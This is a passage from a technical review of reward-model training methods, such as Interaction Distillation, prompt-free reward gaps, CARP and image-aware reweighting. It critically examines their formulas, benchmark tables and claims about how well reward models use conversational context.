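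He tried weights $\eta$ from 0.2 to 10 on the distillation loss. Results were stable between 0.4 and 1, with the best accuracy at 0.8 and the best win rate at 1, and he infers that distillation matters about as much as learning the preferences. The weights don't show this, because the two losses have different scales. If both sequences have $l$ tokens, the distillation loss as printed can't exceed $\sqrt{2/l}$, which is 0.08 for 300 tokens and 0.04 for 1,200. By comparison, a reward model that only guesses has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69. Because the limit falls with length, the supervision is probably weakest in long conversations, where an early remark is easiest to miss.

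The printed formulas are also slightly inconsistent. Each teacher token's weights sum to one over both sequences, but the reward model's simulated weights sum to one within each block. If a teacher token divides its attention equally between the sequences, its weights sum to 0.5 in each block, and the reward model can't match them exactly. Li and colleagues avoid this by applying softmax to each of the teacher's blocks separately. The mismatch is probably harmless, since the closest match spreads the missing weight evenly over the tokens.

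The teacher and the simulated maps add about 5% to training time and 3% to memory. Developers can discard both after training. The reward model's architecture hasn't changed and it scores each response in the usual way, so inference takes no extra time or memory.

### What the loss can change

The reward depends only on the last token's final state, so in the last layer only that token's attention affects the reward. For a 300-token sequence, that attention is one of 300 rows in a within-sequence block. The mask doesn't block any of the last token's attention, so its simulated row is the same as its real attention, and the loss acts directly on that row.

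The other 299 rows and both cross-response blocks describe attention that the model never uses to compute the reward. Training on them can still help, because it changes the query and key weights that all tokens share and the states from lower layers. For example, it might make the states for "allergic to peanuts" and "peanut butter" easier to match. But this affects the reward much less directly than the name "interaction" suggests.

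Nothing in the loss marks the allergy turn as relevant, either. The reward model is trained to match the teacher's attention pattern, and the teacher was not trained on preferences. If the teacher's last token attends mostly to separators, the reward model will learn to do that too.

Training on SNLI might help, since it teaches the teacher model to recognise contradictions. However, SNLI's examples are pairs of single sentences, while the two texts here are whole conversations that are identical until the final response. Giving the teacher the context as the first text and one response as the second would be closer to SNLI.

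### Different tokenizers and long contexts

The loss subtracts one map from the other entry by entry, so both models must divide the text into the same tokens. Li and colleagues used BERT-base as both teacher and student, so their tokens matched. Llama 3 and DeBERTa have different tokenizers, and in describing the method, Zang doesn't explain how to align their maps.

Suppose Llama's tokenizer produces 300 tokens for a conversation and DeBERTa's produces 330. If the code compared tokens at the same position, the positions would be off by 30 tokens by the end, and the target for the allergy turn could come from a different remark. Aligning the attention maps by word would avoid this. For each pair of words, the code could sum the weights over the attended word's tokens and average over the attending word's tokens. It would also need a rule for matching attention heads, because Llama-3-8B has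 32 per layer and DeBERTa-large has 16.

Length is also a problem because the teacher's input contains the context twice. DeBERTa usually handles inputs of up to 512 tokens. Two 60-token responses would leave 392 tokens, or 196 for each copy of the context, so none of the contexts over 300 tokens that Dou and colleagues labelled would fit. DeBERTa can accept longer inputs, but they would exceed the lengths it was trained on. The description doesn't cover overlong inputs either. Truncating the combined input at the end would remove the rejected response first, and truncating each sequence at the start could remove the mention of the allergy.

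### Accuracy and win rates

Zang trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on RMB and *RewardBench* (2024). RewardBench contains contexts with chosen and rejected responses, covering chat, reasoning and safety. The strongest competing methods are WARM and InfoRM, which tries to filter irrelevant information out of the reward model's internal representation.

| Reward model | RMB, helpful | RMB, harmless | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
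|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.63 | 66.71 | 90.03 | 49.99 | 74.21 | 61.42 | 66.50 |
| WARM | 56.84 | 67.58 | 91.02 | 52.98 | 77.42 | 63.44 | 68.21 |
| InfoRM | 58.90 | 66.02 | 91.45 | 53.12 | 79.12 | 62.90 | 68.59 |
| Interaction Distillation | 59.07 | 68.11 | 92.23 | 54.56 | 78.34 | 67.23 | 69.92 |

Interaction Distillation beats the standard model on every subset and by 3.4 points on average. It beats InfoRM by 1.3 points, and more than half of that lead comes from the reasoning subset.

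The exact figures are uncertain because versions of the paper disagree. The third version gives averages of 68.08% for Interaction Distillation and 64.83% for the standard model in its table, but 68.25% for Interaction Distillation in its text. The lead is about the same, at 3.25 points. The standard model's 56.63% is its helpfulness score in the table above, but Zang, Ning and colleagues list it under harmlessness. One of the two is probably a copying error. If so, the ten-point gap between their standard model and Dou and colleagues' on harmlessness may not reflect a real difference between training setups. (The WARM average above is recalculated from its six scores, because the paper's 68.50 doesn't match them.)

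Zang also trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare their answers. The table gives wins, ties and losses per 100 prompts for the policy trained with Interaction Distillation, averaged over five rounds.

| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37, 39, 24 | 42, 36, 22 | 49, 21, 30 |
| WARM | 29, 50, 21 | 47, 21, 32 | 48, 12, 40 |
| InfoRM | 25, 56, 19 | 38, 34, 28 | 39, 26, 35 |

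Excluding ties, the win rates against the standard model are 60.66%, 65.63% and 62.03%. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the five rounds used different prompts. Against InfoRM, the totals across all tasks are 102 wins and 82 losses for every 100 prompts per task. If the rounds used different prompts, even this lead is hard to attribute to chance. If GPT-4o judged the same 100 prompts per task five times, equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

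Zang reports that all differences were significant at the 5% level in Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. He may have tested individual verdicts rather than the five rounds of judging, because a two-sided test on five pairs can't give a p-value below 0.0625. Repeated judging doesn't show how much the results would vary if PPO were run again.

None of these tests changes the context while keeping the responses fixed, and the masking test in the paper covers only the standard model. A distilled model could therefore score higher on all these measures and still prefer a response that recommends satay to the allergic user. Running the distilled model on the reversed pairs in RPR would take little work and would test this directly.

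### Which parts of the method matter

Zang removed or replaced parts of the method and measured how this changed the average win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness and the average accuracy on RMB.

| Change to the method | Win rate | RMB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No within-sequence term | −8.30 | −1.48 |
| No cross-response term | −2.44 | −0.55 |
| DeBERTa teacher not tuned on SNLI | −5.41 | −2.06 |
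| BERT teacher tuned on SNLI | −0.16 | −0.11 |

The within-sequence term seems to account for most of the improvement. If each round used new prompts, the standard error of a difference between two of these win rates is about 3 points, so the 8.30-point drop is probably real and the 2.44-point drop could easily be chance. If the prompts were the same each time, the standard error is about 6 points, and even the larger drop is inconclusive.

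Zang concludes that attending to the prompt matters more than comparing the two responses. But the within-sequence loss term covers every pair of tokens in a sequence. With 240 context tokens and 60 response tokens, 64% of the attention entries are for context tokens attending to one another, and only 16% are for response tokens attending to the context. Applying the loss to each group of entries separately would show which one helps.

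The result for the untuned teacher is more puzzling. The full method is only 1.92 points more accurate than the standard model on RMB, so losing 2.06 points puts the untuned-teacher version slightly below the standard model. Yet policies trained with it won about 58% of decided comparisons against the standard model's. Perhaps the reward model improved in ways that RMB doesn't measure, or perhaps the standard policy came from an unlucky training run.

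*VIRT* also suggests that copying attention alone would bring modest gains. Adding the attention loss to a plain model that processed its two texts separately improved accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points on four datasets, while a model that processed them together was ahead by 3.6 to 23.9 points. Li and colleagues' complete system did much better, but mostly because it also combined information from the two texts when scoring them, a step that Interaction Distillation lacks.

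### Attention or label noise

Zang argues that defects in attention limit reward models more than noisy labels do. His evidence is that his method beats others that mainly address noise. Results on RMB give the claim some support. Distillation alone adds 1.9 points to the standard model, and flipping labels that look wrong adds 0.4. Together they add 4.1, so distillation adds 3.7 points to a model that already uses label flipping, while flipping adds 2.2 to a distilled model.

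The gain from a remedy is a poor measure of how serious the problem is, since a weak remedy for a serious problem can easily help less than a good remedy for a minor one. Label flipping, for example, can only correct the errors it detects, and it may introduce new ones. It is also unclear whether distillation works by repairing attention, since Zang doesn't compare it with a control such as distilling from a teacher attention map with shuffled entries.

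Reward models that already have full attention provide a partial check. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) trained 400-million-parameter encoders that read both responses together without a causal mask. Three models, each specialised in one domain, averaged 86.4% on *RewardBench*, but a single model trained on all the data got 75.6%. An older DeBERTa reward model of the same size got 64.9%, and only 38.5% on reasoning, which is worse than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model with a causal mask got 91.0%. Pan cautions that the comparison isn't like for like, because the official evaluation doesn't show a model both responses at once. The gap of almost 11 points between the specialised models and the single model, which share an architecture, suggests that performance still depends heavily on training when a model has full attention.

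Her printed example also raises doubts about what the benchmark measures. It contains a general instruction to choose the more accurate answer and the two answers, but no user question, although according to the caption the format includes the problem statement. If her specialist reached 91.2% on reasoning without the questions, a model can do well on that subset without using the context. Interaction Distillation also makes its largest gain over the standard model on reasoning.

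Comparing the two causes directly would require cleaner labels. Researchers could have several careful annotators relabel part of HH-RLHF, then train standard and distilled models separately on the old and new labels. If the standard model trained on the new labels beat the distilled model trained on the old ones, label noise would be the more serious limit, at least on that dataset.

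## Measuring how much of a reward depends on the context, and using it in training

AttnRM and Interaction Distillation change where a reward model attends, which does not necessarily change how much the context affects the reward. Other methods estimate how much a preference depends on the context and adjust training accordingly. They make this estimate by comparing the rewards for the same responses under many contexts, reconstructing the request from the response, or training a second reward model that receives only part of the context.

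### The prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues split a reward into a prompt-free part, which stays the same in every context, and a prompt-related part, which varies with the context. They estimate the prompt-free part of the reward gap between two responses without training another model.

Let $\Delta(x)$ be the reward gap between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ under context $x$, and let $G$ be the prompt-free gap. The remainder, $\Delta(x) - G$, is the prompt-related gap. Mao and colleagues choose $G$ so that the remainder favours neither response on average:

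$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1, y_2)}\big[\sigma(\Delta(x) - G)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The sigmoid turns the remainder under each context into a probability that $y_1$ wins, and these probabilities must average 50%. The average gives more weight to contexts that were more likely to have produced these two responses.

Suppose there are only two possible contexts, which are equally likely and have gaps of 3 and 1. The prompt-free gap is then 2, which leaves remainders of 1 and −1. These correspond to probabilities of 73% and 27%, which average 50%. If the first context instead has a probability of 0.9, the prompt-free gap is about 2.84 and the remainders are 0.16 and −1.84. Almost all of the first context's gap now counts as prompt-free, although the reward model hasn't changed.

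The average probability falls steadily as $G$ rises, so a binary search can find the right value. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, $G$ must lie between −10 and 10. In the equal-probability example, the search starts at 0, where the average is 84%. That is too high, so $G$ must be above 0. At 5 the average is 7%, which is too low, so $G$ must be below 5. Eleven halvings narrow the range to 0.01. Each step reuses the same gaps, so most of the computation goes into calculating them. With 32 contexts, each pair needs 64 passes through the reward model instead of two.

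A plain average of the rewards would be simpler, but a few extreme values could dominate it. In Mao and colleagues' example, one response gets a reward of 1,000,000 in 0.1% of contexts and 0 in the rest, while the other gets 0 in those contexts and 1 in the rest. The first response's average is higher by about 999, although the second response is better in 99.9% of contexts. Their condition gives a gap of 0.998 in favour of the second response. The sigmoid helps because it limits the influence of any single context. Mao and colleagues instead attribute the plain average's failure to rewards having different zero points in different contexts, but such shifts would cancel here because both responses have the same distribution of contexts.

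They derive the condition from information theory, requiring the preference implied by the prompt-related part to carry as much information as possible, but none about the prompt-free preference. They prove that the condition gives an optimal split, but other splits can be optimal too. The requirements apply to the dataset as a whole, so an error on one pair can cancel an opposite error on a similar pair. The condition is still a sensible definition because it rules out such errors on each pair.

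### Sampling contexts

To compute the average, one needs to know how likely each context is given the two responses. Bayes' rule makes this easier:

$$P(x \mid y_1, y_2) \propto P(x)\,P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$$

Developers can therefore use importance sampling, drawing contexts at random from the dataset and weighting each one by the probability of both responses given that context. If they generated the responses with their own language model, they can calculate the weights by multiplying its token probabilities. The weights don't depend on the reward model, so developers need to calculate them only once for the whole of training.

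For most public datasets, developers can't calculate these probabilities. Mao and colleagues then give the pair's own context a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among the other sampled contexts. (Their printed formula subtracts $G$ only in the term for the pair's own context. This must be a misprint, because the definition subtracts it under every context.)

### Responses that identify their context

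A response often reveals its context. Suppose each token in two 150-token noodle recipes is 10% more likely after the noodle conversation than after a question about photosynthesis. The noodle conversation then gets about 2.6 trillion times as much weight as the photosynthesis question. If the other contexts are all this unrelated, the average effectively includes only the noodle conversation, so the whole gap counts as prompt-free, even if the model prefers the sesame noodles solely because of the allergy.

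Mao and colleagues describe the equivalent choice, $p = 1$, as pessimistic. When no other context can confirm that a preference depends on the context, they treat it as prompt-free. But lower values of $p$ can be nearly as restrictive. If $p$ is above one half, their condition implies that

$$\big|\Delta(x_{\text{own}}) - G\big| < -\ln(2p - 1)$$

The limit is 0.22 for $p = 0.9$ and 1.61 for $p = 0.6$. In the earlier example, where $p = 0.9$, changing the second gap from 1 to −100 would make the context matter a great deal but lower the prompt-free gap only from 2.84 to 2.78. Mao and colleagues list only the clustering method and a smoothing weight as hyperparameters specific to their method, although $p$ determines how much of a gap can count as prompt-related.

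Lowering $p$ gives more weight to contexts such as the photosynthesis question, where the correct reward gap between two recipes is unclear. Random sampling will rarely find the most useful contexts, which would make both recipes plausible but reverse the preference, as when the user loves peanuts.

Even with those contexts, the measurement doesn't isolate a fault in the reward model. Suppose a language model is 100 times as likely to write the satay recipe for the peanut lover as for the allergic user, and equally likely to write the sesame recipe for both. The peanut lover's conversation then gets 99% of the weight. A sound reward model that prefers the right recipe by 4 points in each conversation would still favour satay by 3.98 points in its prompt-free reward. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt-free reward depends on the data distribution as well as the model, so a large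 value doesn't prove prejudice.

### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues use the estimate to choose which pairs the model trains on. For each sampled pair, they calculate the prompt-free gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Pairs with a gap below a threshold go into the next training batch. The others return to the dataset, up to a limited number of times, because they may become useful as the model changes. After each update, the algorithm divides the latest gaps into two clusters and moves the threshold partway toward the boundary between them.

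Small gaps here include negative ones, where the prompt-free part favours the rejected response. Training on such a pair must weaken that preference or strengthen the prompt-related part, and either would help. If the prompt-free part already strongly favours the chosen response, further training on the pair may only reinforce a preference that doesn't depend on the context.

The algorithm can give mislabelled pairs more influence than ordinary training does. If a labeller accidentally chose a garbled recipe over a clear one, the prompt-free gap would be strongly negative, so the algorithm would keep the pair in the batch while postponing many correct pairs.

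Any benefit may simply come from concentrating on difficult pairs, not from measuring context dependence. When $p$ is high, the prompt-free gap is close to the whole gap, so the algorithm mostly selects pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only narrowly gets right. Mao and colleagues discuss selecting pairs by the whole gap, but their experiments compare their method only with ordinary training and RRM, which adds artificial pairs to the data. Running the same algorithm with the whole gap would show whether splitting the gap helps.

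### Results of prioritising pairs

The table gives Mao and colleagues' RewardBench accuracies, each averaged over three training runs. The first two groups use a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and altered versions of the SHP dataset. The last uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 300,000 pairs from a larger public collection.

| Data and training method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
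|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased, ordinary | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Length-biased, prioritised | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Reversed pairs added, ordinary | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| Reversed pairs added, prioritised | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| No reversed pairs, ordinary | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| Standard 8B, ordinary | 93 | 50 | 67 | 78 | 72 |
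| Standard 8B, RRM | 95 | 56 | 75 | 82 | 77 |
| Standard 8B, prioritised | 96 | 59 | 81 | 89 | 82 |

In the length-biased data, the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs. Prioritising puts more of the exceptions into each batch and raises the average score by 5.2 points, mostly through gains in Chat and Safety. The standard deviation between runs was about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. But the prioritised model still scores below the 50% expected from guessing on Chat-Hard and Safety. Developers could also have rebalanced this dataset by counting tokens, so prioritising would be more valuable against a shortcut that nobody had identified.

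In the adversarial-prompt test, adding the reversed SHP copies with their length instructions lowers accuracy under ordinary training from 52.0% to 46.4%. Prioritising raises it to 51.6% (the four category scores average 51.3%). Prioritising therefore prevents most of the drop, but adding data in which the context decides the preference does not improve the model's accuracy on RewardBench.

Mao and colleagues explain that the algorithm favours the original pairs because the reversed copies are easier to learn. The algorithm may therefore have protected the model partly by postponing the copies. Their plots show the prompt-related gap growing for both kinds of pair, which suggests that the model also learned from the copies. However, the plots use the same estimate that the algorithm uses to select training pairs. A better test would be to add and remove the length instruction on new pairs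 and check whether the model's choice changes.

The 8B result is the strongest, with prioritising beating ordinary training by 10 points and RRM by 5. A 7B Mistral model shows a similar pattern, scoring 66% with ordinary training, 70% with RRM and 75% with prioritising. Mao and colleagues selected their best-performing hyperparameters, but this can't explain the gain, because four combinations tested on SHP ranged only from 70% to 72%.

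They also used reward models trained on SHP to choose the best and worst of several responses, then trained policies on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model during training. MT-Bench scores rose from 7.83 to 8.44 on the first turn and from 6.51 to 8.03 on the second, where the questions follow up on the first. The second-turn gain can't be attributed to the reward model using earlier turns when it chose the responses, because the training requests came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of single-turn requests.

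### Reconstructing the request from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CARP, a method for measuring whether a response reveals the request it answers. CARP trains a decoder to reconstruct the request's embedding from the response. If the reconstruction is poor, the response may be off-topic.

They first collected 20,000 requests with four responses each, one from the original dataset and three from other language models. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal state using a small number of active features, converts each response into 192 active features. The decoder is a linear map that learns to predict the request's embedding from these features. The embedding is the state of the request's last token in layer 14 of Llama-3-8B. The squared prediction error is the semantic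 alignment score:

$$s(x, y) = \big\|L\,u(y) + b - e(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $u(y)$ holds the response's features, $e(x)$ is the request's embedding, and $L$ and $b$ are the decoder's learned parameters. Despite the name, a lower score means better alignment.

Responses to the same request share content but differ in style, so a decoder trained on several of them should learn to use the content. Lu and colleagues prove a version of this under strong assumptions, including that style is independent of the request. But real requests often determine style, as when a user asks for a formal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The proof therefore doesn't show that the score excludes only irrelevant features.

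A response can also be on-topic but wrong. The satay and sesame recipes reveal the request for noodles equally clearly, and the sesame recipe may not reveal the allergy. The score therefore probably couldn't tell the two recipes apart, although it could detect an off-topic answer, such as one about photosynthesis.

### How the reconstruction error changes the reward

CARP adds the difference in reconstruction error to the Bradley–Terry loss:

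$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CARP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) + k\big[s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

The coefficient $k$ controls the strength of the term. If we define $r' = r + ks$, this becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for $r'$. A sufficiently flexible model would therefore learn the same $r'$ as the reward under standard training, apart from a constant for each context:

$$r(x,y) + k\,s(x,y) = r_{\text{standard}}(x,y)$$

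$$r_{\text{CARP}}(x,y) = r_{\text{standard}}(x,y) - k\,s(x,y)$$

The plus sign in the loss therefore produces a penalty in the final reward. Suppose a standard model prefers one response by 1 point, but that response's reconstruction error is 0.2 higher. With $k = 10$, its penalty is 2 points larger, so the preference reverses. Developers can discard the decoder after training because the reward model has learned to include the penalty. The formula also suggests a simple comparison with a standard model that isn't retrained but has the penalty, $ks$, subtracted from its reward.

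During training, the term strengthens the update when the chosen response has the lower error and weakens it when the rejected response does. Lu and colleagues report using $k = 64{,}000$ for their 9-billion-parameter model, so an error difference of 0.001 changes the value inside the sigmoid by 64, whereas reward gaps are usually only a few points. Unless the code rescales the errors, pairs with differences that large would get almost the maximum update if the chosen response had the lower error and almost none if it had the higher error.

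CARP would then work largely as a filter on the training pairs. The reward probably wouldn't reach the value in the formula either, because the model trains for only two epochs and the extra term is active only in the second. Comparing CARP with training that leaves out the pairs where the decoder disagrees with the label would show whether the exact size of the error matters.

### Why refusals look off-topic

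A good refusal can have a high reconstruction error. If a user asks how to make a weapon, the decoder can reconstruct the request more easily from step-by-step instructions than from a short apology, which contains few details. CARP could therefore reduce training on a pair in which the labeller correctly chose the refusal, and its final reward would penalise refusing.

Lu and colleagues handle this with a threshold $\tau$. If the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected response's by more than $\tau$, they drop the CARP term for that pair and use the ordinary loss. They set $\tau$ to 0.005, which affects about 7% of the training pairs.

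The threshold depends only on the size of the error difference, so it can't identify refusals reliably. A refusal that repeats the request may fall below the threshold and still lose influence, while a mislabelled pair with an off-topic chosen response may exceed it and be trained on as usual. The safety scores suggest that the threshold solves only part of the problem, since CARP lowers safety accuracy compared with standard training, from 89.73% to 88.24% in the 9B model and from 83.24% to 79.05% in a 2B model.

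The same problem could arise without a harmful request. If the allergic user asked directly for satay, the best response might explain the danger and suggest another dish, but a satay recipe could still give the lower reconstruction error.

### Results for CARP

To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 chosen responses to be longer or more flattering. The decoder, trained on several responses per request, gave the original a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. With one response per request, the figure was 79.3% for 20,000 training requests and 83.3% for 80,000. Training on several responses therefore seems to help, but the lead over the 80,000-request version is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are independent.

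When used to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, the decoder was right only 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the error provides information that preference labels don't. They may be right, since both responses in a pair usually address the request. But the result also means that the error doesn't help identify the better response in typical pairs. Their argument for the effect on the reward assumes that chosen responses usually have lower errors than rejected ones, and in the training data they found that the errors were only slightly lower.

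The RewardBench results are better. The weighted average in the table below takes account of the number of pairs in each category.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 9B | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
| RRM, 9B | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
| CARP, 9B | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |
| Standard, 2B | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 72.46 |
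| RRM, 2B | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
| CARP, 2B | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 74.54 |

For the 9B model, CARP raises the weighted average from 83.22% to 86.83%, with gains in Chat-Hard and Reasoning and small losses in Chat and Safety. Its lead over RRM is only 0.9 points. For the 2B model, RRM has the higher weighted average, but CARP has the higher average when each category counts equally. Lu and colleagues report results for the best-performing $k$ for each model, which may overstate CARP's performance, and they had to adapt RRM's treatment of ties to their training setup.

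Lu and colleagues tested context use more directly by rewriting each answer in two long versions, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the request. The standard 9B model preferred the on-topic version in 50.0% of cases, while CARP preferred it in 64.2%. Both versions were long, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain the gain. When the versions differed in length but not content, the standard model scored 24.6% and CARP scored 48.0%, close to the 50% expected from a model indifferent to length.

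These results support using CARP to penalise answers that drift off-topic. They don't show that it helps with details from earlier turns, because Lu and colleagues trained and tested it mainly on single-turn requests. They also acknowledge that it may reward an answer that is on-topic but false.

### Reward models that ignore images

For models that process images and text, an image is part of the context. Suppose a user uploads a photo of noodles and asks what the topping is. One response says crushed peanuts and the other says sesame seeds. Judging which is right requires the photo, but a reward model may still learn to choose based on the responses' wording.

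Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested this with reward models built on InternVL2-8B, which processes images and text. They used three preference datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated the responses. In POVID, the rejected responses are good answers with false details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected faulty responses. The table gives accuracy when the training and test pairs come from the same dataset.

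| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, so the labels can be predicted almost as well from the text alone as from the text and images together.

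The rules are often specific to one dataset. When Li and colleagues tested each standard model on the two datasets it wasn't trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on its own test set but 47.8% on RLHF-V. POVID's inserted errors often add descriptions that the question didn't ask for, so a model can recognise a rejected answer without checking the image. Text-only models remained accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the answers, so length was not the main cue.

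To measure what happens when the text-only rules fail, they also divided the pairs in each out-of-distribution test into those that the text-only model ranked correctly and those that it ranked wrongly. The standard image-and-text model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group, a difference they call shortcut-failure degradation. This strongly suggests that the two models share shortcuts, but some pairs may be mislabelled or difficult for any model. Comparing two standard models trained with different random seeds would show how much of the difference comes from such pairs.

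### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li and colleagues train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and use its errors to reweight the main model's loss. For a pair with main loss $\mathcal{L}$ and text-only loss $\mathcal{L}_t$, the weight and new loss are

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = w\,\mathcal{L}$$

The training code treats $w$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the main model can't reduce the loss by changing the weight. The table shows the effect for several reward gaps between the chosen and rejected responses, with the size of the weighted loss's slope in the last column.

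| Text-only gap | Main model's gap | Weight | Pull on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| −1.5 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the text-only model already ranks the pair confidently, so the main model learns almost nothing from it. In the third row, the wording points to the wrong response, so the pair gets much more influence. The pair in the last row has a high weight but little effect because the main model already ranks it correctly. If a mislabelled pair is equally hard for both models, its weight is only 0.50, which limits how far the method amplifies bad labels.

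Li and colleagues also use information theory to show that if the image removes a fraction $\rho$ of the uncertainty left by the text, the weight is approximately $1/(2-\rho)$. The weight would then range from 0.5, when the image adds nothing, to 1, when the image settles the preference. This describes averages for well-trained models. Individual weights can fall far below 0.5, as the first row shows, so a single pair's weight doesn't reliably measure how much that pair depends on its image.

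### Results of the reweighting

Reweighting raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gain outweighs the loss if the reward model has to score new kinds of data. A small loss would also be expected if the model relies less on dataset-specific shortcuts. Smaller versions of InternVL2 gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar datasets, so the benefit isn't confined to one model size.

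Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations of training and test datasets. This drop and the accuracy gain are fairly strong evidence that the main model relied less on the text-only rules, but they don't establish that it used the relevant part of the image. Swapping in an image that reverses the correct answer would test that directly.

Li and colleagues also used each reward model to choose among 64 responses from InternVL2-8B. GPT-4o scored the selected responses on three benchmarks, where higher scores are better.

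| Reward model's training | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting improved results in all nine comparisons, though some gains were small. Selecting answers with the standard RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5 points compared with no selection, while selecting with the reweighted model raised it by 1.1. Selecting by reward can therefore make answers worse when the reward model has learned shortcuts, and reducing those shortcuts can reverse the harm.

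### Whole contexts and individual segments

None of these methods shows which part of the context is relevant. Mao and colleagues replace the whole context, Lu and colleagues compress the request into one embedding, and Li and colleagues remove the entire image. A large prompt-related gap could come from the turn that mentions the allergy or just from the word "quick" in the last request.

Mao and colleagues' estimate would be easier to interpret if it used edited versions of one conversation instead of random contexts. If the versions differed only in the allergy turn, the prompt-related gap would measure the effect of that turn. It would also be harder to tell which context a response came from, because the responses to every version would still be noodle recipes. However, someone would have to choose which part of the conversation to edit.

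Li and colleagues' method may be easier to adapt to conversations. They suggest replacing the text-only model with one designed to capture another shortcut. A developer could train a second reward model on only the current request and the responses, then give more weight to pairs that this model ranks wrongly. This would emphasise pairs that need earlier turns without anyone having to mark the relevant turn. It would work only if the dataset already contained enough of those pairs.

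## Training pairs in which the context decides the preference

When few of a dataset's labels depend on the context, developers can add pairs that a model will get wrong if it judges the responses alone. The methods below differ in how much of the context a model must read to get the new pairs right. RRM requires the model to distinguish responses that answer the request from those that don't. Crome changes one quality of a response at a time. The RPR dataset keeps the request and both responses fixed and changes only the circumstances that determine which response is better.

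### Responses borrowed from other conversations

Liu and colleagues derive RRM from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. In their graph, the context and the two responses determine a contextual signal, meaning how much better one response serves the request. The responses alone determine an artifact, which covers length, formatting and stock phrases. The label should depend only on the contextual signal, so the added pairs are meant to remove any influence of the artifact on the label.

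Liu and colleagues build these pairs by shuffling the dataset twice, which gives each context two responses from each of two unrelated examples. With its own two responses, each context has six, which form 15 pairs.

| Responses in the pair | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both from this context | 1 | The original label |
| One from this context, one borrowed | 8 | This context's own response wins |
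| Both borrowed | 6 | Tie |

Each response is preferred in four mixed pairs in its own context and rejected in four in other contexts. A rule such as "prefer the longer response" therefore gives no advantage on these pairs on average.

Many of the new pairs are too easy to be worth training on. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with ties labelled 0.5. This increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so the ordinary model's prediction was already within 0.2 of the label for about two-thirds of the pairs it scored.

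### Topical match and reading a segment

If the noodle conversation borrows an explanation of photosynthesis, a reward model can rank both recipes above it using only the word "noodle" in the last request. This is topical match, which means recognising that a response is about the requested subject. To read a segment, the model must also let the segment's content affect which of two on-topic responses wins. Only the original pair depends on the allergy, and all 14 added labels would stay the same if the user loved peanuts instead.

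Four of the added pairs train the model to raise the reward for satay, because the method also ranks a context's rejected response above every borrowed one. Liu and colleagues assume that the rejected response is still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it for that context, but an irrelevant explanation is safer than satay for the allergic user.

They also claim to prove that the added pairs eliminate the arrow from artifact to label. A simple reward function shows why this fails:

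$$r(x, y) = m(x, y)\,\big[6 + g(y)\big]$$

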